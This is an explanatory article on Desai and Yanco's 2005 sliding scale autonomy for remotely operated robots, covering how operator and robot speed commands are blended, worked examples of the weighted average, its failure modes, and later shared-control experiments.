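# Holly Yanco and Munjal Desai's sliding scale autonomy for shared robot control

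## Fixed autonomy modes and the idea of a sliding scale

Sliding scale autonomy lets the operator of a mobile robot create levels of autonomy between a few preprogrammed ones. Desai and Yanco (2005) described such a system in *Blending human and robot inputs for sliding scale autonomy*, presented at a robotics workshop in Nashville. Holly Yanco, a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, had by then spent several years watching people operate search-and-rescue robots. She later joined a project to build robots that can assess their own performance, described in *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense* (Aguirre, 2018). Munjal Desai worked with her on combining human and robot commands, and afterwards on whether operators trust robots appropriately.

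Understanding sliding scale autonomy requires knowing the ways a person and a robot can divide control. These range from teleoperation, in which the person directly controls the robot from a distance with no help from the robot's own decisions, to full autonomy, in which the person at most names a task and the robot senses, plans and moves by itself. Shared control covers everything in between, where both the person and the robot affect the motion.

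Engineers have usually divided this range into steps. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did so in a 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (2024), count ten levels in that scheme. At one of the middle levels, the computer chooses an action and performs it unless the human objects. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues used five levels in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, a 1997 paper on robots for space work. The lowest was teleoperation. In "guided" control, a human always directs the robot, but the robot can avoid obstacles or grasp things by itself. In "traded" control, the robot does most of the task and a human takes over completely for the hard parts. The top two levels were supervision, where a human watches and can stop or correct the robot, and teaming, where both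 work independently and talk to each other. When a programmer builds a step like these into a robot, it becomes an autonomy mode, a preset division of work between operator and robot.

### Four modes in one hallway

Desai and Yanco built on the autonomy modes of a robot from the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory (INEEL), a US Department of Energy site that used robots to survey contaminated areas. In *Dynamic-Autonomy for Remote Robotic Sensor Deployment*, Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and colleagues explain that teleoperation needs good video and an unbroken radio link, which thick concrete shielding often blocks, while attempts at full autonomy had ignored the limits of what a robot can perceive and decide. The laboratory therefore built a robot that an operator could shift between teleoperation and full autonomy, and took it to a rescue competition in 2002. In *Dynamic-Autonomy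 for Urban Search and Rescue*, Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble write that the robot then had four modes and a commercial wheeled base with a camera, a laser range finder on the front, 17 sonar sensors around the middle, and bump strips at both ends.

Suppose this robot is in a hallway, and an overturned chair blocks the hallway's left half. The operator is in another room, sees the robot's camera feed and sensor readings, and wants the robot to reach the far end.

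In teleoperation the operator does all the driving. She has to notice a chair in the way, judge the gap and steer through it, and if she misjudges it, the robot hits the chair. The robot takes no initiative except to stop when it loses communication.

In safe mode the operator still steers, but the robot checks her commands against its sensors. If she drives at the chair, the robot stops just short of it, and she has to find the way around. The robot also won't perform a task if it lacks the power or working sensors to do it. According to Bruemmer and colleagues, this protection lets the operator drive faster and more confidently, because she doesn't have to watch the robot's immediate surroundings as closely.

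In shared mode, which is narrower than shared control in general, the robot steers. It picks its own path around the chair, reacting to whatever it senses within about six to ten meters. The operator occasionally gives it a general direction, often at the robot's request. For example, she might send it left where the hallway forks beyond the chair. The laboratory's most successful competition runs took place mostly in this mode.

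In the autonomous mode, the operator circles an area on a map the robot has made, and the robot plans the whole route there. This mode was not yet complete at the 2002 competition because the mapping did not work with the rest of the control software, though it did shortly afterwards.

This list jumps from safe mode, in which the operator steers the whole time and the robot can only stop her, to shared mode, in which the robot steers the whole time and she can only nudge it. No mode suits an operator who wants some help getting past the chair but wants to do most of the steering herself. Blending is meant to fill such gaps by combining the operator's and the robot's commands into one. As a hypothetical example, suppose her joystick calls for one meter per second and the robot's software calls for 0.4 because of the chair. A rule that chooses between the commands would give one of those two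 speeds, while blending could give 0.7 or any other value between them, depending on how much weight each command has.

The fixed INEEL modes allowed some adjustment. An operator who wanted to push a chair aside could override the obstacle protection and set a limit on resistance instead, so that the robot pushed until the force against it passed a threshold. This setting controlled when the robot stopped pushing, not how the operator's and robot's commands were combined.

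### Several meanings of "sliding"

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change how much a robot decides for itself while it is working. Mixed initiative is adjustable autonomy in which either the robot or the person can start a change in who controls what. Sliding scale autonomy, in Desai and Yanco's sense, is the ability to create new autonomy levels between the preprogrammed ones. If the operator in the hallway can press a button to go from safe to shared mode, the robot's autonomy is adjustable. If the robot can also make that switch when it detects that she is stuck, the arrangement is mixed-initiative. Neither example is sliding scale autonomy, because both only switch between existing levels.

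Researchers at the time did not keep to these distinctions. INEEL used "sliding autonomy" for the ability to switch between its modes during a mission. It also called its control system "mixed-initiative", mainly because the robot could protect itself, ask for help and refuse commands. Bruemmer and colleagues left it to future research whether the robot should change its own autonomy level when the operator was slow or silent.

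*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, by Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, used "sliding autonomy" as another name for adjustable autonomy. They preferred "sliding" because they thought "adjustable" suggested a level fixed before the work starts. Their three robots assembled a square frame from four beams and four connectors, with a remote human available to help. The human stepped in only when the robots asked in the "system-initiative" version, but could also step in unprompted in the "mixed-initiative" version.

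The Carnegie Mellon system allowed finer divisions than a choice among whole-robot modes, since a person could take over one component of a task, such as monitoring whether a step had succeeded, and leave its execution to the robot. Sheridan and Verplank distinguish sharing control, where the human and computer are active at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Sellner and colleagues divided the task into smaller pieces and traded control of those, while Desai and Yanco kept the task whole and had the person and robot share the command. Desai and Yanco's terminology also changed somewhat, and a paper they published in 2009 describes a continuum of autonomy instead of new levels between old ones.

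Confusion over these terms has persisted. A 1999 symposium offered a usable definition of adjustable autonomy, "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation", but when Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers a quarter of a century later, they found that some authors gave similar definitions to different terms, others drew fine distinctions between near-synonyms, and others did not define their terms. They propose "variable autonomy" as an umbrella term. A good result for "sliding autonomy" in an older paper may therefore be a result about switching, which is not evidence for blending.

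### Why fixed modes seemed inadequate

The case against fixed modes began with observations of how operators used them. Baker and Yanco (2004), in *Autonomy mode suggestions for improving human-robot interaction*, reported that operators rarely changed modes, even when doing so would have improved their performance. Their remedy was to have a search-and-rescue robot suggest the change. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, in *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, had reached much the same view from watching rescue competitions. One of their design guidelines is that an interface should help the operator decide how much autonomy suits the situation.

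Yanco set out the problem more fully in a US National Science Foundation research award worth $464,888, which ran from March 2006 to February 2012. Yanco had by then studied search-and-rescue robots, operated from a distance, and robotic wheelchairs, operated by the person riding in them. The award text, republished on Grantome, lists five problems from that work. Users did not switch modes effectively, could not intervene after a long period of autonomy, and lacked situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. Interfaces presented information ineffectively, and robots confused bystanders by acting in unexpected ways.

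The second of these problems is familiar in automation research. Reinmund and colleagues cite Mica Endsley's statement that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know what is going on and be able to take over when needed. When the robot gets stuck in the hallway after driving itself for ten minutes, the operator has to take over without knowing about the chair or which way the robot is facing.

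Returning control to the robot is also difficult because, as Kortenkamp and colleagues pointed out, the robot has no information about what the human changed in the meantime. In their example, a user meant to have the robot's left arm grasp a light but commanded the right arm by mistake, and it picked up a fire extinguisher. The software kept waiting for the left arm to grasp, so the user noticed the mistake and corrected it. But the right arm was still holding the extinguisher, and the robot needed extra checks of its other arms to detect this. Every complete handover carries this kind of risk, and a robot with fixed modes makes its larger changes of control by complete handover.

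Blending could make it easier for operators to take over, because they are already contributing to the motion. It is much less clear that blending helps with the first problem on Yanco's list, since someone who seldom chooses among four modes may not choose better among dozens of levels. Operators may also lose track of which mode the robot is in. Bruemmer and colleagues warned of this mode confusion for a robot with four modes, and levels that differ only slightly may be even harder to tell apart.

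The award listed four areas of work. The first was "blending user and robot inputs to create sliding scale autonomy", and the others were changing autonomy levels automatically, summarizing the robot's state and past actions for the user, and interacting with bystanders. Yanco planned three years of designs and experiments on rescue robots and wheelchairs, followed by two years of validation on a third application, an assistant for elderly or disabled people.

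The results in the final report were rather different. They include a controller that appears around the user's hand on a multi-touch screen, which emergency responders learned to drive with in a few minutes. The report also describes design guidelines for telepresence robots, which let a person attend a distant place by video, and a prototype named Hugo that could drive itself to a given room. It gives no result for sliding scale autonomy. The award's record therefore doesn't show that the method worked, but the omission isn't evidence that it failed, because the report is short and the award also produced three theses and 17 conference and workshop papers.

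### The robot that would not drive forward

An incident from Yanco's field studies, at the 2002 robot rescue competition of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, shows both how a finer scale might help and how limited that help might be. *Rescuing Interfaces*, by Yanco and Drury, describes a mock disaster site with fallen blinds, overturned furniture and piles of debris, where operators at a remote station had to find mannequins standing in for victims. Judges deducted points when a robot bumped into a victim or damaged the site. During one run, a robot would not drive forward into a panel of clear Plexiglas. Its operator did not understand why it had stopped, became frustrated, switched to manual control and drove the robot through the panel.

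The robot was right, but its operator could overrule it. Bruemmer and colleagues wrote of their own robot that human error "loses much of its sting" when the machine can countermand dangerous orders. With fixed modes, that is true only until the operator changes mode, and operators are most tempted to do so when the robot blocks a command. This was probably not a novice's mistake, because Drury and colleagues note that the robots' developers drove them in these competitions.

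An intermediate level might have softened the collision. The operator went from a robot that would not move to one with no protection. A level in between could have let the robot move forward slowly, so that it touched the panel instead of breaking through. Such a level would be even more useful where the robot is wrong, for instance where its sensors register a hanging blind as a wall and the operator has good reason to push on. But these two situations can look the same from the remote station, because in both the camera shows a way through and the robot will not take it.

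A finer scale gives the operator more ways to act on a belief about the obstacle, but it doesn't correct the belief. It could even hide the disagreement between operator and robot, because a robot that slows when its own command opposes the joystick may just seem sluggish, while one that stops makes it clear that something is wrong. This operator had no explanation for the refusal, such as a message that the sensors had found a solid surface directly ahead. Drury and colleagues traced all the critical incidents they analyzed to operators' lack of awareness of the robot's status, location or surroundings, and the Plexiglas case fits that pattern well. It belongs less to blending than to the third of the four areas in Yanco's award, telling the user what the robot is doing and why.

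## How the 2005 system blended commands, and what its tests showed

Desai and Yanco replaced the choice among modes with six settings. Two of them concern distance from obstacles and the other four concern speed.

The force fields are virtual walls that can be set from zero to four robot lengths out on each side of the robot. The robot stops when an obstacle reaches one of them. This distance matters a lot indoors. A robot as wide as it is long needs a gap three lengths wide when the walls are one length out on both sides, and nine lengths wide when they are at their maximum. In the hallway with the overturned chair, the operator would probably have to pull the walls in before the robot could pass.

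Obstacle avoidance, which sets the distance at which the robot begins to steer around something in its way, ranges from 5 to 15 robot lengths. This minimum is greater than the force fields' maximum, so if both distances are measured from the robot, the robot has at least one length in which to turn before a virtual wall stops it.

User speed comes from the operator, and robot speed comes from the robot. The speed limiter restricts user speed. The speed contribution setting blends the two speeds by determining each one's share of the final speed.

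Few operators would want to adjust six values while driving, so the system also has presets, each storing a combination of values. The familiar modes can be described quite well as presets. A teleoperation preset would give the operator the whole share and switch off the force fields, the limiter and obstacle avoidance. Turning the force fields back on would make the robot behave much as in the INEEL safe mode, and giving the robot the whole share would make it drive itself. An operator can create a new level by changing one or more values, without anyone having to program a separate mode.

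Pappas, Chiou and colleagues used blending differently in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020). They fixed the operator's and robot's shares at one half each and made this blend one of several autonomy levels that the operator or robot could switch to.

### From the gamepad to the wheels

The operator drives with a gamepad. The software removes hand jitter from her signal, then the speed limiter, if on, reduces her command. Meanwhile, the robot generates its own command, and a component called the arbitrator combines the two according to the speed contribution. Finally, the software checks the combined command against the force fields and stops the robot at a virtual wall.

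The force field check comes last, so it applies to whatever the arbitrator produces, however large the operator's share. An operator with nine tenths of the speed contribution still can't push the robot past a virtual wall without shrinking the wall. The system doesn't blend this check with the other commands, so the robot can block the operator's commands just as it can in safe mode.

But it does separate that refusal from the other kinds of help. With these settings, the operator in the Plexiglas incident could have shrunk the virtual wall to zero and kept the speed limiter on.

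### A worked example

Desai and Yanco print no formula for the arbitrator. The natural reading of their description is a weighted average:

v = w·h + (1 − w)·r

Here h is the operator's command, r is the robot's, and w is the operator's share, between 0 and 1. The result, v, goes on to the force field check. Each command has a forward part and a turning part, and the formula applies to both.

Suppose the operator commands a forward speed of 0.8 and no turn, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The robot's software commands a forward speed of 0.4 and a turn of 0.5, away from the chair. If the operator's share is 0.75, the forward speed is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the turn is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Other shares give the following results.

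| Operator's share (w) | Forward | Turn | Turn ÷ forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The last column shows how tightly the robot curves, which doesn't change linearly with the shares. At equal shares, the robot makes half the turn its software commanded but moves faster than commanded, so its path bends only a third as sharply as it would under the software's command alone (0.42 against 1.25). The resulting path is closer to the operator's than to the software's, rather than halfway between them. In general, the side that commands the higher forward speed has more influence on the path than its share suggests.

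The position of the speed limiter therefore affects the robot's path. If the limiter halves the operator's forward command to 0.4 before the arbitrator receives it, equal shares produce forward 0.4 and turn 0.25. The turn-to-forward ratio is now 0.625, exactly halfway. The limiter has both slowed the robot and moved its path toward the one its software commanded. If the limiter had instead come after the arbitrator and scaled down the whole blended command, the robot would have followed the same path as it would without the limiter, only more slowly.

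If the operator lets go of the gamepad, her command falls to zero but the robot's does not, so under the formula a robot with equal shares would keep moving at forward 0.2 and turn 0.25. The weighted average alone is not enough to tell whether the 2005 robot did this. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used the same formula for a robot arm but avoided the problem. They used the blend only for the arm's direction and took its speed from the joystick, except very close to the target, so the arm did not move unless the user was moving the joystick. Their weight is the robot's share, the reverse of w here, so zero means teleoperation. They describe theirs as the first working system in which a user could set the share directly at any point in a task, though the 2005 speed contribution looks like a forerunner.

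Later researchers have kept using the weighted average. Pappas and colleagues write it as separate equations for forward and turning speed, with the same constant share in both. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that 32 blended inputs, making blending the second most common approach after optimization. One system in their review gives each direction of motion its own weight. On the hallway robot, that would let the operator keep control of the speed while the robot did most of the steering.

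### Why six settings do not make one scale

The phrase "sliding scale" suggests a line from teleoperation to full autonomy. Yanco had measured autonomy this way a year earlier. In *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, Yanco and Drury (2004) assigned each system two percentages that add up to 100, one for the time the robot carries out its task on its own and one for the time a person must control it. They rated a robotic wheelchair at 75% autonomy and 25% intervention because it kept to the middle of paths and avoided obstacles while its user gave directions.

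That measure works when the person and the robot take turns, but when their commands are blended, both act the whole time, so no period can be assigned to just one of them. Shares of speed could replace shares of time, since w and 1 − w also add up to one, but speed contribution is only one of the six settings, and the others don't have to change with it.

An operator might create two levels for the hallway. The first gives her a quarter of the speed contribution and has no force fields. The second gives her three quarters and has virtual walls two robot lengths from obstacles. In open space, the robot does more of the driving at the first level. Near the chair, it has more control at the second, because the virtual walls stop it two lengths short whatever the operator does, while at the first level she can still add forward speed toward the chair. Neither level is simply "more autonomous",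 because each gives the robot more to do in a different respect.

Some pairs of levels can still be ranked. For example, adding force fields and changing nothing else gives the robot more authority. The settings therefore form a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz reach a comparable result in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, where their measures of what a robot can achieve produce both partial and total orderings of the algorithms it might run.

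The same difficulty affects scales of autonomy generally. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) object that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning that it isn't always clear which of two actions is the higher. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Desai and Yanco's settings mostly concern self-directedness. An operator can give the robot the entire speed contribution, but whether she should depends on how well it detects obstacles such as chairs, which the settings don't change.

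Another objection to one-dimensional scales is that the robot can gain control only if the person loses it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. Of these, 178 defined it by how little a human operator is involved. Kim and colleagues treat human involvement and robot autonomy as independent, and reject the inference that 90% of one leaves 10% for the other. A drone swarm, for instance, can involve a great deal of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents Ben Shneiderman's related view that designers should often pursue high automation and high human control together.

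The 2005 system fits this criticism only in part. Its speed contribution is a fixed quantity, since any increase in the robot's share reduces the operator's. But when the software removes hand jitter, it does more and the robot also follows the operator's intention more closely. Presets may be another exception. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) gives end-user programming as a case where a robot acts by itself and the user still gains control, because the robot follows a program the user wrote. An operator who chose a preset's values beforehand would have some control of this kind, even at a level where the robot did all the driving.

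A designer could still build a true scale from the six settings by putting a series of presets in order and having one slider move through them, changing several values at once. That might well be easier to use than six separate controls. But many orders are possible, and the designer would have to decide, for example, whether a virtual wall comes before or after a larger robot share.

### What the robot did in the tests

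Desai and Yanco tested the settings by switching them on or off and observing the robot's path. They repeated the runs "several times" and drew paths that represented the robot's typical behavior.

With the force fields on, the robot stopped at the virtual wall. Under robot control, it turned toward open space. When human input was blended in, it made a closer pass than it had under its own control. This is expected from the weighted average, because an operator who pushes straight ahead weakens the robot's turn, as in the table above.

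The drawn path shows that the operator's input had an effect, but whether the effect was good depends on what an operator would have been trying to do. A closer pass may get a robot through a cluttered room, while beside an injured person it leaves a smaller margin for error.

The remaining tests covered the limiter and obstacle avoidance. The robot slowed down when the limiter was on, and it went around one obstacle and around two. Avoiding two is somewhat harder, since turning away from one can point a robot at the other.

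These runs show that the mechanism works. The settings changed the robot's motion as their descriptions suggest, and the robot could act on a command that came partly from a person and partly from its own software. Desai and Yanco recruited no participants, reported no performance measures such as completion times or collision counts, and did not compare blending with fixed modes. The tests therefore don't show whether people drive better with the system, or whether an operator with six settings would do better than one with four modes.

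The tests also leave two smaller gaps. A typical path omits the variation between runs, so the reader can't tell whether an untypical run was a slight wobble or a collision. Switching a setting on and off shows that it has an effect, but not how the robot's behavior changes as the setting moves through its range. This omission matters because the case for a sliding scale depends on the intermediate values.

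Tests like this remain common. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant an informal demonstration or no user evaluation. Among the studies with more than two, the median was ten. The 2005 paper's testing was therefore not unusually limited for its field, but that doesn't strengthen its evidence about operators.

Pappas and colleagues ran a small comparison of blending with teleoperation. Three expert operators drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, with a one-second delay on their commands and a slow video feed. Each made four runs by teleoperation and four with equal blending. With blending, the average time fell from 205 seconds to 158, and average collisions per run fell from 2.8 to 0.25. These large differences are evidence that blending can help when communication is poor. But the statistical tests treat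 twelve pairs of runs as independent when they came from only three people. The experiment also compared blending only with teleoperation, so it can't separate the benefit of blending from the benefit of having any protection against collisions. A mode that merely stopped the robot before it hit something would have reduced collisions too.

Collier and colleagues had 24 participants grasp objects with a robot arm. Giving the robot a larger share of control improved performance but reduced the participants' sense of being in control. A plot of the robot's path could not have shown the second effect. The researchers also tested how far apart two shares must be before people notice a difference, which designers of any sliding scale need to know. They used shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

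### Speeds, not goals

The 2005 arbitrator combined the operator's and the robot's speed commands without estimating where the operator wanted to go. A turn toward open space is sensible if she only wants to keep moving. But if she is heading for a narrow doorway on the left and the open space is on the right, the robot's command opposes hers, with the same weight it would have when steering her away from the chair.

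In their experiment, Collier and colleagues told the software which object the user was supposed to grasp, and it moved the arm straight toward that object. The robot's share of the control always served the user's purpose, but only because the experimenters had supplied the goal. Operators at disaster sites are often exploring and may have no destination to supply, so Pappas and colleagues took avoidance software that normally steers toward a target and replaced the target with "straight ahead". Like Desai and Yanco's robot, theirs could help its operator avoid obstacles without being given her destination, but it could not detect when an obstacle was the place she wanted to reach.

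## When blending helps and when it fails

The case for blending depends on three assumptions: a person and a robot have different strengths, both are useful at the same moment, and a weighted mixture of their commands keeps the strengths of each.

The robot and the operator have different strengths. A laser range finder measures the gap beside a wheel better than an operator can judge it from a forward-facing camera, but the operator can tell a hanging blind from a wall. Blending has an advantage over switching only when both contributions are useful at the same moment, for instance when the robot keeps its distance from a wall while the operator steers along it looking for a victim. If the robot drives better in the hallway and the operator drives better in the rubble beyond it, switching control between them works just as well.

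The claim about the mixture is the weakest, but it holds when the operator and the robot are both trying, imperfectly, to do the same thing. Suppose both aim for the middle of a doorway, and their errors are unrelated and equally large on average. The errors partly cancel, so the average of the two headings is typically off by about 0.7 (1/√2) times as much as either one.

But suppose the overturned chair stands in the middle of a wider hallway, with room to pass on both sides. The operator commands a forward speed of 0.8 and a turn of 0.5 to the left. The robot's software commands a forward speed of 0.4 and a turn of 0.5 to the right. Either command alone would steer the robot away from the chair, but with equal shares the turns cancel, the forward speed is 0.6, and the robot heads straight for it.

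Unequal shares may not be enough to prevent a collision. If the operator's share is 0.75, the robot moves forward at 0.7 and turns left at 0.25. Its path then bends little more than half as sharply as it would under her command alone (0.36 against 0.63), so it may still clip the chair. The intermediate shares that a sliding scale offers all give paths between the operator's and the software's, and they can steer the robot into the chair because it is also between those two paths.

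In the 2005 system, a virtual wall would stop the robot before it hit the chair, as long as the force fields were on, so the likely failure is a standstill. To get past the chair, the operator would have to accept the robot's choice of side or increase her share of control, and she may have to back up first.

In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem for robots that choose among separate actions. The average of "up" and "right" is not an available command, so they mix the probabilities of the actions instead. In the hallway, an equal mixture of "left" and "right" would send the robot each way half the time, but never down the middle. The robot would still have to stick to its choice, because a new random draw at every step could bring it back toward the chair. Cubuktepe and colleagues also treat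 switching as a special case of blending in which one side always gets all the weight. Switching avoids the cancellation because the robot follows only one side's command at a time.

### Letting uncertainty set the share

Software can calculate how to divide control from the probability that the robot is wrong, instead of leaving the choice to the operator. Owan, Garbini and Devasia did this in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) for a robot arm that puts a peg in a hole, a task that stands in for drilling in aircraft manufacture. They cite Desai and Yanco's work as an earlier example of a continuously sliding level of autonomy.

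The arm follows a planned path to where the hole should be. The true position is unknown, but the software has an estimate of how large the error tends to be: a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, which was 10 millimeters in the experiment. As the arm moves, the software measures the distance d from the peg to the expected surface. It then calculates the probability that the peg has already reached the real surface, because that surface is higher than expected:

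P = ½ [1 − erf(d / (σ√2))]

Here erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under a bell curve. The robot's share is 1 − P and the operator's is P. The arm moves to the average of the planned position and the operator's, weighted by these shares.

The robot's share of control is 0.98 at 20 millimeters from the expected surface, 0.84 at 10 millimeters, and 0.5 at the surface. The operator therefore gains control near the end, when the camera shows her where the hole really is. Her hand controller also pulls her toward the planned path, and the pull weakens as the robot's share falls, so she can feel when the plan is becoming less reliable.

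One experienced user made 70 runs with this system, and the robot made 70 by itself. The robot alone failed more than half the time when the hole was more than 6 millimeters to the side of its expected position. With the user's help it succeeded every time, even at 30 millimeters, though the average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. The experiment had no teleoperation runs, so the results don't show whether the user would have done as well alone.

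An earlier rule, which Owan and colleagues describe for comparison, does the opposite and gives the robot more control as it nears the goal. It reflects uncertainty about what the person is reaching for, while Owan's rule reflects uncertainty about the hole's position. Near the goal, software can be more certain of the person's target, but an error in the hole's position begins to matter. A designer who wants to divide control according to confidence must first decide which of these two kinds to use.

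In the hallway, a calculated share would usually be unequal, so the two turns wouldn't cancel exactly. But if the share slid from the robot to the operator while they were steering to opposite sides, it would pass through the value at which their turns cancel. Disagreement also caused trouble in the peg experiment, where the share flickered rapidly when the two inputs were far apart and the peg was close to the surface. The researchers added a filter to smooth it. The method also needs a good estimate of the robot's errors. If the sensors register a hanging blind as a wall and the software calculates a low probability of error, the operator gets little control when she most needs it.

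### Inferring the operator's goal

Desai and Yanco left the blending of goals for later work. The peg method does not blend goals because it assumes that the person and the machine already share one. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa's approach addresses this problem. As Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) describe it in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, the software predicts what the operator intends and then decides how far to correct her command toward that prediction. The correction is small when her command fits the predicted goal and large when it does not.

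Inferring the operator's destination would help when she is heading for a narrow doorway and the robot is heading for open space. Once the software infers that she wants the doorway, its own command points there too. A chair in the middle of a hallway is harder, because the operator and the software can agree on the far end as the destination and still choose to pass the chair on different sides. The software would also have to infer her route.

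Wrongly inferring the operator's intention can also do more harm than not inferring it at all, since the software corrects most heavily when the operator's commands don't match its prediction. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review centered on healthcare, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) write that systems typically provide more autonomous assistance when confidence in the inferred intention is higher, and that poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts. They consider the problem especially serious for devices that read muscle or brain signals, which are much noisier than joystick input.

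Trautman (2015), in *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy*, proposes combining probabilistic models of the person and the robot:

p(h, f) ∝ ψ(h, f) · p(h) · p(f)

Here p(h) is the probability of each path the operator might intend, given her commands so far, and p(f) is the probability of each path the robot might take, given its measurements. The function ψ is larger for pairs of paths that lie close together. The robot takes the next step of the most probable pair, then repeats the calculation with new data. Nobody sets the operator's share of control separately. If her commands arrive two seconds late or go missing, p(h) spreads over more paths and has less influence.

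This goes part of the way toward blending goals, because it concerns where the operator is heading and not only her present speed. Whether it avoids the chair depends on the shape of the probabilities. If each prediction is a single bell curve and ψ ties the two paths tightly together, the most probable path is another weighted average:

f = (a/σₐ² + b/σ_b²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

The operator's predicted path is a, the robot's is b, and the two σ's are their uncertainties. If the uncertainties are equal, the robot again goes down the middle. To avoid this, the model has to treat left and right as separate possibilities with a low probability between them, so that the robot takes one or the other. Trautman reports no experiment but outlines a fuller version that could do this, with several possible paths for the operator and a term for how the robot's path fits with the movements of people nearby.

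A simpler remedy is to stop averaging commands that can conflict. Farhadi and colleagues describe "parallel" schemes in which the person and the robot control different aspects of the motion. If the operator controlled only the speed and the robot did all the steering, their steering commands could not cancel out, but the operator could no longer choose which side to pass on.

### Experiments on switching and fixed modes

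The older experiments mostly concern switching. In the Carnegie Mellon assembly study, Sellner and colleagues compared teleoperation and full autonomy with two versions of sliding autonomy. In the system-initiative version, the operator helped only when asked, and in the mixed-initiative version, the operator was free to step in. They had planned to use newcomers as operators, but used two project members instead because the newcomers were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Each operator made 12 teleoperated runs, 16 system-initiative runs and 20 mixed-initiative runs. The robots made another 24 by themselves.

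Teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds per beam, while the arrangements with some autonomy took 437 to 492 seconds. Sliding autonomy was nearly as fast as full autonomy. The robots succeeded in 75% of runs on their own and 96% under teleoperation, with sliding autonomy generally in between. For one operator, however, helping only when asked was no more reliable than leaving the robots alone. The researchers explain that this arrangement can help only if the robots detect their own failures. The tests used two expert operators, which is too few to show how other people would do.

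*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005), from the Idaho laboratory, compared safe mode with shared mode, in which the robot drives. In one experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition each had 60 seconds to find five objects. They found an average of 2.87 in shared mode and 2.35 in safe mode. In another, 120 volunteers worked in teams of six to find three mannequins. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds, compared with 641 in safe mode, and made fewer driving errors. These results are good evidence that novices did better when the robot drove, but they don't test switching, because each participant used only one mode, or blending, because the robot temporarily yielded to the joystick when someone redirected it.

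In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues tested switching between control modes more directly. Twenty-four participants drove a simulated robot through a maze and back, and 23 produced usable data. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings. In another, participants had to judge whether pairs of rotated three-dimensional objects were identical. Each participant drove once by joystick alone, once by choosing destinations for the robot to reach by itself, and once with a button for switching between the two.

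| Control | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomous driving | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Switching | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Switching was the fastest and had about as few collisions as autonomous driving, but participants found it more demanding than letting the robot drive. Unlike the operators Baker and Yanco had described, they switched effectively, perhaps because they had only two modes, thorough training and a prize for good performance. The maze also suited switching because the robot and the operator had difficulty in different places. One of them could always take over, so the experiment did not test situations that need both at once.

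### Experiments on blending

Two experiments from the University of Melbourne varied the robot's share of a blended command. Each had 24 participants, who moved a real robot arm with a hand controller while watching it on a screen. The researchers kept the share constant within each run, so neither experiment tested changing it during a task.

In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), participants followed a moving target while tapping a rhythm. The robot's share of control was either low (0 or 0.2) or high (0.6 or 0.8). With a high share, participants followed the target more accurately, reported a lower workload and trusted the robot more. But their tapping did not clearly improve, and their pupil size, another sign of mental effort, did not clearly change. They may have found the task easier without having much more attention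 to spare.

The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of teamwork, because the robot's command was always the correct position. The error in the blended position was therefore the operator's error multiplied by the operator's share of control. Raising the robot's share from 0.2 to 0.8 would cut that error to a quarter even if the participants moved their hands exactly as before.

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, had participants reach for a series of targets with a robot share of 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Fitts' law predicts the time a person needs to reach a target from its distance A and width W, using an index of difficulty, ID = log₂(A/W + 1). The researchers added the robot's share, γ, and fitted this equation to their results:

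time = −0.28 + 0.54·ID − 0.08·γ − 0.18·γ·ID

The last term means the robot's help saves more time on harder reaches. For the hardest reach (ID 4.62), the equation gives 2.2 seconds without help and 1.5 seconds with a share of 0.8. For the easiest (ID 2.79), it gives 1.2 and 0.8 seconds.

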